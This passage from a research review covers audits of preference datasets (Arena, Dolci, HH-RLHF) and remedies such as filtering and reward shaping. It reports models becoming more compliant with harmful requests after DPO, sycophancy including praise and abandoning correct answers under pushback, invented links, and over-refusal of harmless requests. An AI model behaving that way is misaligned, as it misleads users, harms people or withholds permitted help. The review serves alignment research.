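Voters' dislike of refusals was the largest effect on Arena. In the pairs with the highest values of this feature, one response refused a toxic request and the other often fulfilled it, and voters nearly always chose the one that complied. Voters also disfavoured responses that avoided sexual descriptions, by 14 points, and this effect remained when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

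They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, the model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, and the model trained after 1,000 swaps scored 46.2%. Accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. The intervention was small, since the two Arena releases contain about 240,000 comparisons before filtering.

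Deleting pairs was not enough to stop the drift toward lists and bold type. Swapping labels may work better, because a swapped pair trains the model toward the opposite preference. But Movva and colleagues don't report a run with the same 1,000 pairs deleted, so the advantage of swapping is unproven.

The corrected reward model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers did not use it to train a chat model. A developer would also need to check that it doesn't favour refusing harmless requests. Some of the pairs with the strongest refusals are debatable. In one, the user wants a fictional interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints at having eaten the others, and swapping the label trains the reward model to prefer declining. Someone could read all thousand pairs before swapping their labels.

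Arena also uses the votes to rank models by Elo score. Swapping the same 1,000 labels changed the scores of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Asking a language model for the reasons

An older approach has a language model read the pairs and suggest why one response won. In constitutional AI, a model judges responses by a list of written principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the process by starting from existing labels and looking for a short list of principles that a language model can use to reproduce as many of those labels as possible.

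For each pair, a model proposes several principles that could explain the label, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. For each pair, the model then classifies each remaining principle as favouring the first response, favouring the second or not applying. The researchers discard principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs and rank the rest by the number of labels they match minus the number they contradict.

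To look for biases, they generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and tested them on about 13,000 votes. Choosing an overly long response matched 57.1% of the relevant votes in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. Choosing neutrality over information matched 40.8% in Arena but 58.0% in PRISM. This agrees with Movva and colleagues' finding that Arena's voters dislike noncommittal answers while PRISM's annotators like a neutral tone. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods work so differently.

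Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the top ten features or principles from each. With length controlled, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the votes, against 28 of the 50 principles. When both sets were included in the same regression, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant. Inverse Constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its ten principles remained significant in the joint regression, against four of the ten features. But it missed the preferences for Markdown and for unsafe answers on Arena.

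Language models tend to give broad reasons for preferences. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o explain 18,319 Arena votes and grouped its 4,469 distinct reasons into categories. Twenty-one categories covered over 89% of the reasons, and the most common were clarity, thoroughness and accuracy. "Clarity" is of little use to an auditor because it might mean a better explanation or more bullet points. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) has language models compare items in pairs and combines their reasons statistically. This method recovered features significantly better than asking a language model directly.

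A list of principles also does not specify what to do when they conflict. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same principles in two ways, first by giving them all to an LLM judge and then by counting each principle as a vote. The two procedures agreed on only 73% of pairs, so a constitution describes a dataset only together with a procedure for applying it.

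### The same search on LLM judges

Developers who buy labels from a language model can search its preferences too. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, collected verdicts from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Arena and PRISM. They compared five ways of finding 32 features (the AUC is for GPT-5.1's verdicts):

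| Method | Features with a reliable name | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components of the embedding difference | 4 | 0.63 |
| Sparse autoencoder on the embedding difference | 18 | 0.61 |
| Larger autoencoder, keeping the 32 most predictive features | 7–17 | 0.63 |
| Principal components of a network trained on the verdicts | 0–4 | 0.81 |
| Sparse autoencoder on a network trained on the verdicts | 4–6 | 0.81 |

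The methods that predict the verdicts best produce few features that people can name. Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the methods' accuracy to nonlinear relations between the embeddings and the verdicts, but these networks also received the prompt, which may explain some of the accuracy.

Measured with the 18 named features, all three judges favoured concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility, while people leaned the other way. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also about six points less favourable than people to answers that fulfilled harmful requests. Replacing Arena's voters with such a judge would therefore weaken the bias towards fulfilling harmful requests but introduce other biases.

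The results on Reddit's legal advice forum need more caution. GPT-5.1 agreed with the upvotes only about 30% of the time, so reversing its choices would have predicted the upvotes fairly well. The voters may have preferred the answers it rejected, but an auditor should first rule out an error in how the votes were coded.

### What a list of features leaves out

None of the published features describes agreement with a mistaken user, although other audits found a preference for agreement in three of the same datasets. The embeddings cover only the responses, but whether a response agrees with the user also depends on what the user said. A discovery method can therefore add to a list of suspected traits but not replace it.

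The feature names are also approximate. With 300 test pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a name can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which means it explains about 3% of the variation in the feature. On Arena, "produces explicit or erotic content instead of refusing" raises the win rate by only 1 point, which is hard to reconcile with the 31-point penalty for refusing if both names are accurate. Movva and colleagues advise reading pairs with a range of feature values before trusting a name.

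Some preferences may be impossible to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared models trained on texts and human judgments with models limited to programs and written criteria. Criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in fields such as law and journalism, but as little as 61% in the hardest fields. The judgments were of work such as stories and academic papers, so the figures may not apply to chatbot answers.

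They also estimate how much undiscovered criteria could add:

remaining value ≤ G × μ/(1 − μ) + an allowance for rare, valuable criteria

G is the improvement from the latest round of searching, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If the round improved prediction by 1 point and 20% of its proposals were new, the first term is 0.25 points. The estimate assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria early, but an auditor can use it to decide whether to keep searching.

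All these features are only correlated with annotators' preferences, so an auditor still needs rewriting tests to tell whether annotators like Markdown itself or the content that comes with it. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature that did not influence the annotators. Training runs, such as those on Dolci, are needed to find out which features a model does learn.

### Deciding which preference is a fault

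In the regression, the dislike of refusals in Arena (−31) and the dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment (−34) are similar in size, but they call for different responses. A developer may want to reverse the first in dangerous cases and limit the second to prompts where sustainability is irrelevant. PRISM's annotators disliked both definitive opinions and refusals to give any opinion, so reducing either trait to zero would not match their preferences.

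Some preferences may not deserve much weight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that when people must rate greetings and other routine exchanges, their ratings may carry no information about their values. HH-RLHF's labellers favoured responses that ended with a generic question such as "Anything else?" by 8 points, but probably few of them would defend this as a principle.

Annotators disagree about other preferences. Prose without lists had the largest penalty of any feature in Community Alignment, but the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators preferred it. Adjusting this one feature to each annotator, using up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other votes by up to 1.1 points of AUC. Movva and colleagues suggest personalising such low-risk traits but not political ones, so that a user who likes paragraphs can get them without also getting only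 political views they agree with.

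## Predicting what a model will learn from the Dolci dataset

Most of the audits described so far stop once they have found a preference in the data or in a reward model. Bhalla and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used the 259,922 pairs in Dolci, Ai2's preference dataset for Olmo 3, to predict which behaviours DPO would strengthen or weaken, then trained the model and checked the predictions.

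Goodfire ran SFT on its main test model, Llama 3.1 8B, using Dolci's 2.15 million example responses, then trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the model's activations. Movva and colleagues' autoencoder received only the difference between two responses' embeddings, which came from a separate model. Goodfire's autoencoder uses activations from the model that DPO is about to change and covers the prompt as well as both responses, so it can link a preference to the kind of request in which it occurs. On the Dolci pairs, it reproduces 83% of the variation in the activations, and the audit can't detect anything in the remaining 17%.

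### Starting from a prompt or from a trait

An auditor can search the dataset in two directions. One, the prompt search, starts from a kind of request and looks for the traits that the labels favour there. The researchers group features that tend to occur in the same prompts, for example in requests for taboo fiction, and select the pairs whose prompts express that group most strongly. They also group response features whose chosen-rejected differences tend to rise and fall together. For each combination of prompt group and response group, they check whether the chosen-rejected difference in the selected pairs differs from that in all other pairs. A typical result would be that refusals are mostly rejected when the prompt asks for taboo fiction.

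The feature search starts from a response trait, such as refusing, and looks for the parts of the dataset where the labels favour or penalise it:

1. Sort the features into clusters that tend to be active together. This gave 814 clusters.
2. Sort the pairs into groups by the features that occur in either response. This gave 512 groups with a median size of 401 pairs.
3. In each pair, give a feature +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The average over a cluster's features is the pair's score for that cluster.
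4. For each cluster and group, subtract the average score outside the group from the average score inside it.

The second step ignores which response the labeller chose. Suppose two pairs both involve graphic violence, but the chosen response refuses in one and the rejected response refuses in the other. They belong in the same group, because the goal is to find out whether labellers usually preferred the refusal. If the researchers had grouped pairs by the chosen-rejected difference, the grouping itself would have produced a strong preference in every group.

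The subtraction in the last step removes preferences that run through the whole dataset. Dolci's chosen responses are often much longer than the rejected ones, so many features reach the 1% threshold more often in chosen responses, whatever the subject. Suppose a cluster for giving examples scores +0.05 across the dataset. A score of +0.05 on cooking questions then leaves a difference of zero, while a score of +0.20 on medical questions leaves a difference of +0.15, which is specific to medicine.

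Subtracting each group's and each cluster's overall tendency hides any bias that is equally strong everywhere. If chosen responses used more bold type in all 512 groups, no group would stand out. An auditor therefore needs the plain averages as well. Goodfire's public viewer for the Dolci audit shows both, but its default ranking applies the subtraction, so users must change a setting to see the raw differences.

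The 814 clusters and 512 groups form more than 400,000 combinations, and some will look striking by chance. The researchers recompute each difference separately on the odd and even rows of the dataset and keep a combination only if its difference has the same sign in both halves. This filter is weak on its own, because pure noise passes it half the time. Ranking the remaining combinations by the smaller of their two differences is more useful, because only effects that are large in both halves reach the top. Neither step protects against near-copies of one prompt template that fall into both halves. Goodfire warns in the viewer that the significance scores are inflated and useful only for ranking.

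### How well the predictions did

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues sampled responses to Dolci prompts from the model before and after DPO, ran them through the autoencoder, and measured how much each feature cluster had changed. The predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes for the feature search (R² = 0.9) and 58% for the prompt search. They had expected the prompt search to do worse because its prompt clusters often make up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

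An R² of 0.9 is impressive for a forecast made before training, but the test prompts came from the dataset the model had trained on, so the result doesn't show that the same changes appear on new prompts. The prediction and the measurement also used the same set of features, so any behaviour the autoencoder has no feature for is missing from both and can't lower the score.

The figure also describes how closely the points follow a straight line, and nobody knows the line's slope until the model has been trained. Before training, a developer can therefore learn which clusters should rise or fall, and roughly which should change most, but not by how much (for example, that bold type will go from one response in ten to one in three). Because longer, more heavily formatted responses activate many features at once, a few broad changes in style could account for much of the agreement between the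 predictions and the results. A comparison with a simple forecast based on length and formatting would show whether they do, but the paper doesn't report one. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a post that accompanies the paper, argues that the method has an important advantage over having a language model read the dataset, because the language model would have to guess what the trained model will learn, but the paper doesn't test this claim.

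In *Where do LLM values come from* (2026), Sun, Conmy and Engels measured how strongly models favour each of 265 values, such as luxury or age-appropriateness, on nearly 44,000 queries outside the training data. They then tried to predict how training would change the ranking of these values, using only the training data. For DPO, they averaged the differences in activations between chosen and rejected responses and compared the result with a direction for each value. The predictions were usually better than chance and needed only 1% of a dataset, but Sun and colleagues call the overall results "somewhat inconclusive". Much of what they predicted may reflect a single change in how often the model refuses.

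They also found a case where the chosen-rejected gap would lead an auditor to the wrong prediction. In the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, so an auditor would expect a safer model. But Olmo became less safe when they trained it on these pairs. Their explanation is that even the chosen responses are far less safe than what Olmo would have written by itself. An auditor can check for this by sampling the model's own answers to some of the prompts and comparing them with both responses in the pair. The Goodfire searches don't include this comparison.

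### What the audit found in Dolci

The feature search mostly found traits that occur throughout the dataset, such as formatting, stock refusals and an assistant-like tone. It also found many pairs in which the chosen response complies with an unsafe request and the rejected one refuses. In one example from Goodfire, the model is asked to play a rogue AI in a fictional world called Cyberia and help find a dealer who can supply a certain substance, and the chosen response goes along with the story.

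Separate safety tests confirmed the prediction. After DPO, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 21.7% of harmful requests, up from 15.7%. Other researchers have seen the same decline in safety in Ai2's own models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the released 7B Olmo 3 checkpoints and found that DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers in both the ordinary and the reasoning version. Later reinforcement learning lowered the rate on one of two benchmarks, but neither version got down to the 3.0% that the ordinary version had reached after SFT. Sun and colleagues found that safety-related values became stronger in Olmo during SFT and weaker during DPO. Ai2 (2026) accepts the finding about its dataset but writes that Goodfire traced "part of the regression" to individual pairs, so there may be other causes.

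Perhaps nobody judged compliance to be better in these pairs. In Dolci's delta-learning portion, a pair automatically rewards compliance whenever the weaker model refuses and the stronger one complies. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report results by pair source, but a developer could check it in an afternoon. Choosing more similar responses could reduce the gains from DPO, since *Olmo 3* reports that a strong contrast between the two responses is critical to those gains.

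The prompt search found narrower patterns. In one cluster, users ask about physics, and the chosen response begins with praise. For example, when a user complains that nobody will explain what a photon is, the chosen response calls the concern "profoundly valid", while the rejected response goes straight to a definition. In another cluster, users ask for resources on sensitive topics such as stigma against the unemployed, and the chosen response supplies web links. In a third, users request fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish; the chosen response writes the scene and the rejected one declines. In a fourth, users describe several research datasets and ask which would suit a project.

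The researchers wrote or collected 100 new prompts for each habit and compared the model before and after DPO:

| Behaviour | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user on nonsensical physics questions (GPT-5.5's rating, 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 |
| Links that do not work, in answers about sensitive topics | 37 | 412 |
| Typical features of the fan-fiction genre (average rating) | 3.26 | 3.87 |
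| Names the benchmark that matches an anonymous description | 8% | 25% |

All four changed in the predicted direction on prompts outside the training data, which partly makes up for the limits of the R². The elevenfold rise in invented links is the most dramatic result. A program tested each link by requesting it, so a working site that blocks such requests would count as invented, but that can't explain so large a rise. The physics result is smaller than the label "physics sycophancy" suggests. The average rating of 2.18 is still near the bottom of the scale, and it measures praise, so it doesn't show whether the model also began to endorse the users' mistaken physics.

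### What people still have to decide

A score for a combination of clusters doesn't show whether the preference is a fault. GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each cluster from a sample of its examples, and a person then reads the examples and decides what they have in common. The researchers concluded that the pairs in the fourth cluster teach the model to recognise benchmarks. In their published examples, though, the chosen response names a dataset and explains why it fits, while the rejected response is a single word, such as "coco". Another reader might well have described this as a preference for explained answers. A later test supports the researchers' interpretation, but they had to interpret the examples before they could decide what to test.

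The paper presents what it calls some of the most interesting and egregious results, but it doesn't report how many clusters the researchers looked at or how many of their predicted habits failed to appear. The four successes are selected cases, so they don't give a success rate. Two auditors using the same viewer might also predict different habits. An obvious experiment would be to have several people independently write down their predictions before the model is trained.

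The prompt search can separate refusals of dangerous requests from refusals to give ordinary advice, but someone still has to decide how to classify cases in between, such as a novelist's question about an illegally modified gun.

The audit also requires the individual preference pairs, the model before DPO and the training recipe. The Goodfire team could run it on Olmo 3 because Ai2 had published all of these. For a closed model, only the developer could run the same audit.

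### Four ways to stop a model learning a trait

Once an auditor has decided that a trait is unwanted, the developer can try to keep the model from learning it during DPO. The optimal policy multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor for each trait that the labels reward. In all four remedies that Bhalla and colleagues compared, the developer tries to cancel the factor for the unwanted trait.

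A developer can filter out the evidence for a trait by dropping whole pairs, or by keeping the pairs but excluding the words that express the trait from the training loss.

Reward shaping keeps all the data and adds a term to the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × m + λ × (s₊ − s₋))

Here m is how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one since training began, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and s₊ and s₋ measure how strongly the chosen and rejected responses show the trait. The model learns most from pairs that the formula doesn't yet explain. At the start of training m is zero, and a pair in which both responses show the trait equally has a weight of 0.5 in the model's update. If the chosen response shows more of the trait and the added term is 2, the weight falls to 0.12, because the trait already accounts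 for the label. With an added term of −2, it rises to 0.88. A developer can therefore change the sign of λ to make the model learn a trait more strongly than it would from the labels alone.

Steering adds the trait's direction to the model's activations during training. The model then already produces the trait, so training tends to shift its weights less toward it. After training, the developer stops adding the direction. Inoculation prompting works similarly, but adds an instruction such as "Use emoji liberally" to the training prompts and leaves it out afterwards.

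### Planted goblins

The researchers first tested the remedies on traits they had planted themselves. For about 5% of Dolci's preference prompts, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a new pair in which the chosen response had the trait and the rejected one was neutral. The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding any position on contested questions, and a habit of mentioning goblins, modeled on OpenAI's accident. They also rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses to include the trait, because DPO can hardly amplify a trait the model never shows.

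The model learned the planted traits and mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to a set of test questions, mostly on reasoning and mathematics. Reward shaping, steering and inoculation prompting then substantially reduced most of the planted traits. Filtering individual words worked well on goblins but less well on traits such as formality, which is spread over whole sentences. The researchers didn't filter whole pairs because removing everything they had planted would have restored the original dataset.

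This experiment tests the remedies, but not whether the audit would have found the traits. To detect and suppress each trait, the researchers used a trait direction computed from a separate set of synthetic examples, which they could write only because they knew what they had planted. Goodfire describes the goblin case as proof that its pipeline can both find and fix a known fault, but the paper reports only the fix. To test whether the pipeline can find a fault, somebody would have to plant a trait, give the dataset to an auditor who hasn't been told what it is, and measure how far down the ranked list the auditor has to read before noticing it.

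The planted pairs were also unusually clean, since one model wrote both responses and the two were meant to differ in a single trait. The remedies gave less consistent results on Dolci's own pairs.

### Removing bold type also removes emojis

On Dolci, Bhalla and colleagues began with five formats that became more common during DPO: bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. In each run they tried to suppress one format, then counted all five with a simple text search. They expressed the result as recovery, where 0% means the format is as common as after ordinary DPO and 100% means it is back to its frequency after SFT.

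Word-level filtering and reward shaping gave the best overall results and mostly preserved the model's scores on OLMES, a set of general benchmarks. Results depended heavily on the detector used to measure how strongly a word or response shows the format. The researchers tried trait directions, single autoencoder features and several kinds of small classifier.

Nearly all the combinations also suppressed formats that the researchers had not targeted. A run aimed at bold type, for example, could also reduce emojis and tables. Formats tend to occur together, so a classifier trained to tell bold text from plain text may be detecting heavily formatted answers in general, and the remedy then suppresses that whole style. To prevent this, the researchers trained some of the classifiers with examples of another format among the negative cases, but untargeted formats were still suppressed.

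Single autoencoder features caused less spillover, probably because a large autoencoder divides a broad style into many narrow features. They also removed less of their target format. If one feature responds to bold type in Markdown and another to bold type in mathematical notation, suppressing the first doesn't affect the second.

Spillover is welcome to a developer who wants plainer answers in general, but it is a problem for one who wants to get rid of emojis and keep tables. The headline comparison averages the change in each format over runs that targeted different formats, so a remedy that suppresses every format at once does well on it. A developer with a specific target should therefore look at the results for targeted and untargeted formats separately.

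### Safety after each remedy

For safety, the researchers scored each response along a refusal direction, which they computed from the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then applied filtering, reward shaping and steering to four models. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and they dropped it. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmful responses and the second is the percentage of harmless requests that the model fulfilled:

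| Model | SFT | Ordinary DPO | Steering | Filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 5.9 / 82.0 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 9.4 / 91.6 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100 | 11.6 / 99.6 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 17.9 / 98.4 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

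Ordinary DPO made every model more willing to fulfil both harmful and harmless requests. This included the 70-billion-parameter model, which was trained on the Tülu 3 preference mixture instead of Dolci, so the problem isn't limited to one dataset. The models seem to have learned from the labels to comply in general, which is desirable when the request is harmless.

The researchers filtered the data by dropping the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one. This reversed the loss of safety in all four models, which is the best evidence in the paper that such pairs cause it. However, the researchers picked these pairs with the refusal direction, not from the clusters the audit had found, so the result is evidence about a targeted search for refusals.

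Reward shaping gave the fewest harmful responses, and Bhalla and colleagues conclude that it works best. But in three of the four models it also left the model less willing to fulfil harmless requests than it had been after SFT. Filtering was at least as good as SFT on both measures in every model, though on Llama 3.1 8B the difference in harmful responses was only 0.1 points. Filtering therefore looks like the safer default for a developer who wants to avoid needless refusals. Reward shaping offers more control, since a smaller λ should reduce refusals but allow somewhat more harmful responses. All three remedies kept general accuracy within about a point of ordinary DPO. For the two smaller models, the table shows the best of several settings, which makes the remedies look slightly better than they are.

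The first version of steering did poorly on the larger models. The researchers pushed the model's activations away from refusal while it trained on chosen responses, hoping it would compensate by learning to refuse more strongly. The model appears to have compensated in a different way, because steering the trained model with a refusal direction had less effect than before, even when they recomputed the direction. They then reversed the approach and added the refusal direction while the model processed rejected responses, so that the steering accounted for the refusals there. On the 70-billion-parameter model, this lowered the rate of harmful responses from 17.9% to 8.8%.

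### Deleting the suspicious pairs did not remove the narrow habits

The remedies had much less effect on the habits that the prompt search had found. Reward shaping lowered the praise rating on physics questions from 2.18 to 1.80, reversing a little under half of the increase from DPO. The other three habits hardly improved, and only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

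The filtering results test the claim that the audit can trace a behaviour to the pairs responsible for it. The researchers removed 9,732 pairs whose chosen response contained web addresses, or 3.75% of the dataset. The trained model still produced 354 dead links, compared with 412 without the filter and 37 before DPO. Removing the fan-fiction cluster left the fan-fiction rating slightly higher than before, at 3.91, and removing the cluster about research datasets left benchmark recognition at 28%. The audit correctly predicted that these habits would grow, but the pairs it identified can't have been the main cause, or at least not the only one.

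Bhalla and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the fan fiction. They found a considerably larger cluster of the same stories in the SFT data, so the model had already learned to write them, and any DPO pairs that reward compliance or vivid storytelling could elicit them. Something similar may apply to the links. If DPO teaches the model to give thorough, authoritative-looking answers, and the model already associates links with such answers, it will add links. An audit that looks for links among the chosen responses would miss this effect.

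Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a harmful behaviour already seen in Olmo 2 after DPO. It ranked the training pairs by their likely influence on that behaviour, then retrained the model after deleting the top 30,000 or swapping their labels. Sun and colleagues point out that for any behaviour, some pair will rank as the most influential and another as the one that pushes hardest against it, and the ranking doesn't explain why the pairs that promote it prevailed. Only retraining without the top-ranked pairs can show how much they mattered.

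### Why general sycophancy barely moved

Goodfire expected DPO on Dolci to make the model generally more sycophantic. On a set of 15 sycophancy tests, Bhalla and colleagues found that the model already scored high after SFT and that DPO changed the score only slightly. Reward shaping brought the score back to roughly the SFT level and no lower. When they increased λ further, sycophancy did not change and general accuracy began to fall.

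The formula for reward shaping may explain this, because the added term depends on the difference in sycophancy between the chosen and rejected responses. Outside the physics cluster, the researchers found few pairs with clearly sycophantic responses, so for most pairs the difference is small and probably consists largely of measurement error. DPO was teaching very little about sycophancy for reward shaping to adjust, and a larger λ magnifies the error along with the small signal.

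A second difficulty is that a single direction for sycophancy probably mixes deference to false premises with politeness and warranted agreement, similar to how the classifier for bold type detected formatting in general.

To check that sparse data was the obstacle, the researchers tried the same technique on traits that are easier to find in Dolci. Applying reward shaping to the whole dataset made the model markedly more playful, though at the strongest setting it lost 10.7 points of accuracy. To make the model more poetic, they applied reward shaping only to some 6,400 pairs of creative writing, about 2.4% of the data. The model's creative writing improved in an LLM judge's comparisons, its other answers hardly changed, and its accuracy stayed within a point of the original. A small subset can evidently be enough if its pairs differ clearly in the trait. The physics cluster is much smaller,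 and the praise in its pairs comes with longer and often better explanations.

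## Sycophancy that the preference labels do not explain

Goodfire found few clearly sycophantic pairs in Dolci. Two other studies from 2026 give reason to doubt that an auditor can find the source of sycophancy by reading preference pairs. Both use models whose developers released the training data and a checkpoint from each stage, so the researchers could test the same model before and after preference training.

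### Sycophancy before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* follows three models through training: Tülu 3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) presents as built from public datasets. The researchers ran every checkpoint through three benchmarks:

- SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions and then argues for a specific wrong answer, with pressure that ranges from a plain contradiction to an invented citation. The score is the share of rebuttals that turn a correct answer into a wrong one.
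- A set of opinion questions from Anthropic describes a user's background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the user would score about 50%.
- ELEPHANT is the test of social sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues. The study averages four of its rates.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
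| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
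| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint already had at least 92% of the preference-trained model's score. Preference training raised the score in four of them, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after SFT came from a later stage that has no preference pairs to audit. In that stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised Olmo 3's score on opinions from 81.8 to 93.5.

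The 92% figure is less decisive than it seems because the SFT scores on these benchmarks left little room for an increase. DPO raised Tülu 3's opinion score by 7.2 points, almost half the distance from its SFT score to 100. The ELEPHANT average also omits some large changes. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, DPO made Olmo 3 avoid clear guidance 18 points more often and Tülu 3 16 points more often, but Olmo 3 also accepted the poster's framing 17 points less often. Preference training evidently changed how these models treat users, in ways that partly cancel out.

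### Scoring datasets along a sycophancy direction

To look for the data responsible, the researchers then computed a sycophancy direction for each final model from 450 of the opinion questions. They gave the model each question once with the letter of the agreeing answer and once with the letter of the disagreeing one, and averaged the difference in activations at that letter. The agreeing answer was A in exactly half of the questions, so a preference for one letter should cancel out.

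To check the direction, they used it to steer the models on 20 new prompts in which a user seeks approval for a false belief, weak work or a bad plan. An LLM judge rated the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The average rose from 23 to about 50 for SmolLM3 and from about 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, while the answers stayed coherent. For Olmo 3, adding the direction raised the average only from 27.2 to 28.0, well within the margin of error, but subtracting it lowered the average to 16.2. On the multiple-choice questions, strong steering also made models answer "Agree" when the sycophantic answer was "Disagree", so the direction captures a tendency to say yes as well as deference to the user.

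To score a dataset, the researchers projected each sampled response's average activations onto the direction. A score of zero is the average for all the training data they sampled for that model. SFT and preference data scored the same for SmolLM3 (0.025). SFT data scored higher for Tülu 3 (0.014 against 0.001) and lower for Olmo 3 (0.052 against 0.066). In each family, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets, and training used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs. The researchers conclude that SFT exposes models to more sycophancy overall than preference training does.

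The paper rightly calls high scores suggestive but "not in and of themselves causally definitive", since its experiments did not include retraining a model without the high-scoring datasets. The examples give another reason for doubt. Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of school mathematics problems about named people. In a typical problem, a farmer called Mr. Johnson weighs his cows to check a news report, and the response works through the calculation without flattering anyone. The paper notes that high-scoring examples often name people and use cheerful words. A direction computed at a single answer letter may measure something other than sycophancy when researchers average its score over a long solution.

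Comparing the number of examples is also a poor way to judge their influence. DPO learns from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, so the gap between their scores matters more than the average score. Chosen responses score higher in all three families, by 0.020 to 0.025. If the direction does measure sycophancy, the preference data push toward sycophancy.

### Who labelled the pairs

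The title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* refers to human preferences, and the paper suggests that these may matter less than developers' choices of training data. But people did not choose the winners in any of the three preference sets:

- For Tülu 3, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, had GPT-4o rate responses for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.
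- Dolci, used for Olmo 3, has about 125,000 delta-learning pairs, in which a response by Qwen3 32B automatically beats one by Qwen3 0.6B. Another 125,000 pairs rely on GPT-4.1's judgment, and 10,000 are multi-turn conversations.
- SmolLM3's set combines the Tülu 3 pairs with a version for its reasoning mode, in which Qwen3 32B again supplies the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones.

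The stage-by-stage results therefore apply to model-made labels and to models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They probably don't carry over to human votes, because the labels are so different. In Dolci, when just one of two responses endorses a user's false claim, that response wins only 10.6% of the time. Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the more agreeable response when users made invalid moral claims. Shapira and colleagues trace amplification to labels that favor agreement, so results from a dataset whose labels favor correction can't show what happens when labels favor agreement. User ratings such as ChatGPT's thumbs differ even more, since each applies to a single answer.

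The only human judgments in the study are upvotes on Reddit replies. The researchers scored these replies but did not train on them. The preferred reply scored higher in 52 to 53% of pairs. This slight gap is in the same direction, but votes on Reddit replies written by people are weak evidence of how people vote on chatbot answers.

The SFT data may also reflect earlier preference training. Much of it consists of responses from commercial chat models that had already been trained on preferences. One of those models could have learned a sycophantic habit from human votes and passed it on through answers that another developer included in an SFT set. The paper acknowledges that it can't detect this.

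### When two models write the pairs

The second study, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), attributes sycophancy to the models that write the responses. It tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model initially answered correctly. The user then objected with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones.

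| Training of Olmo 3 7B after SFT | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
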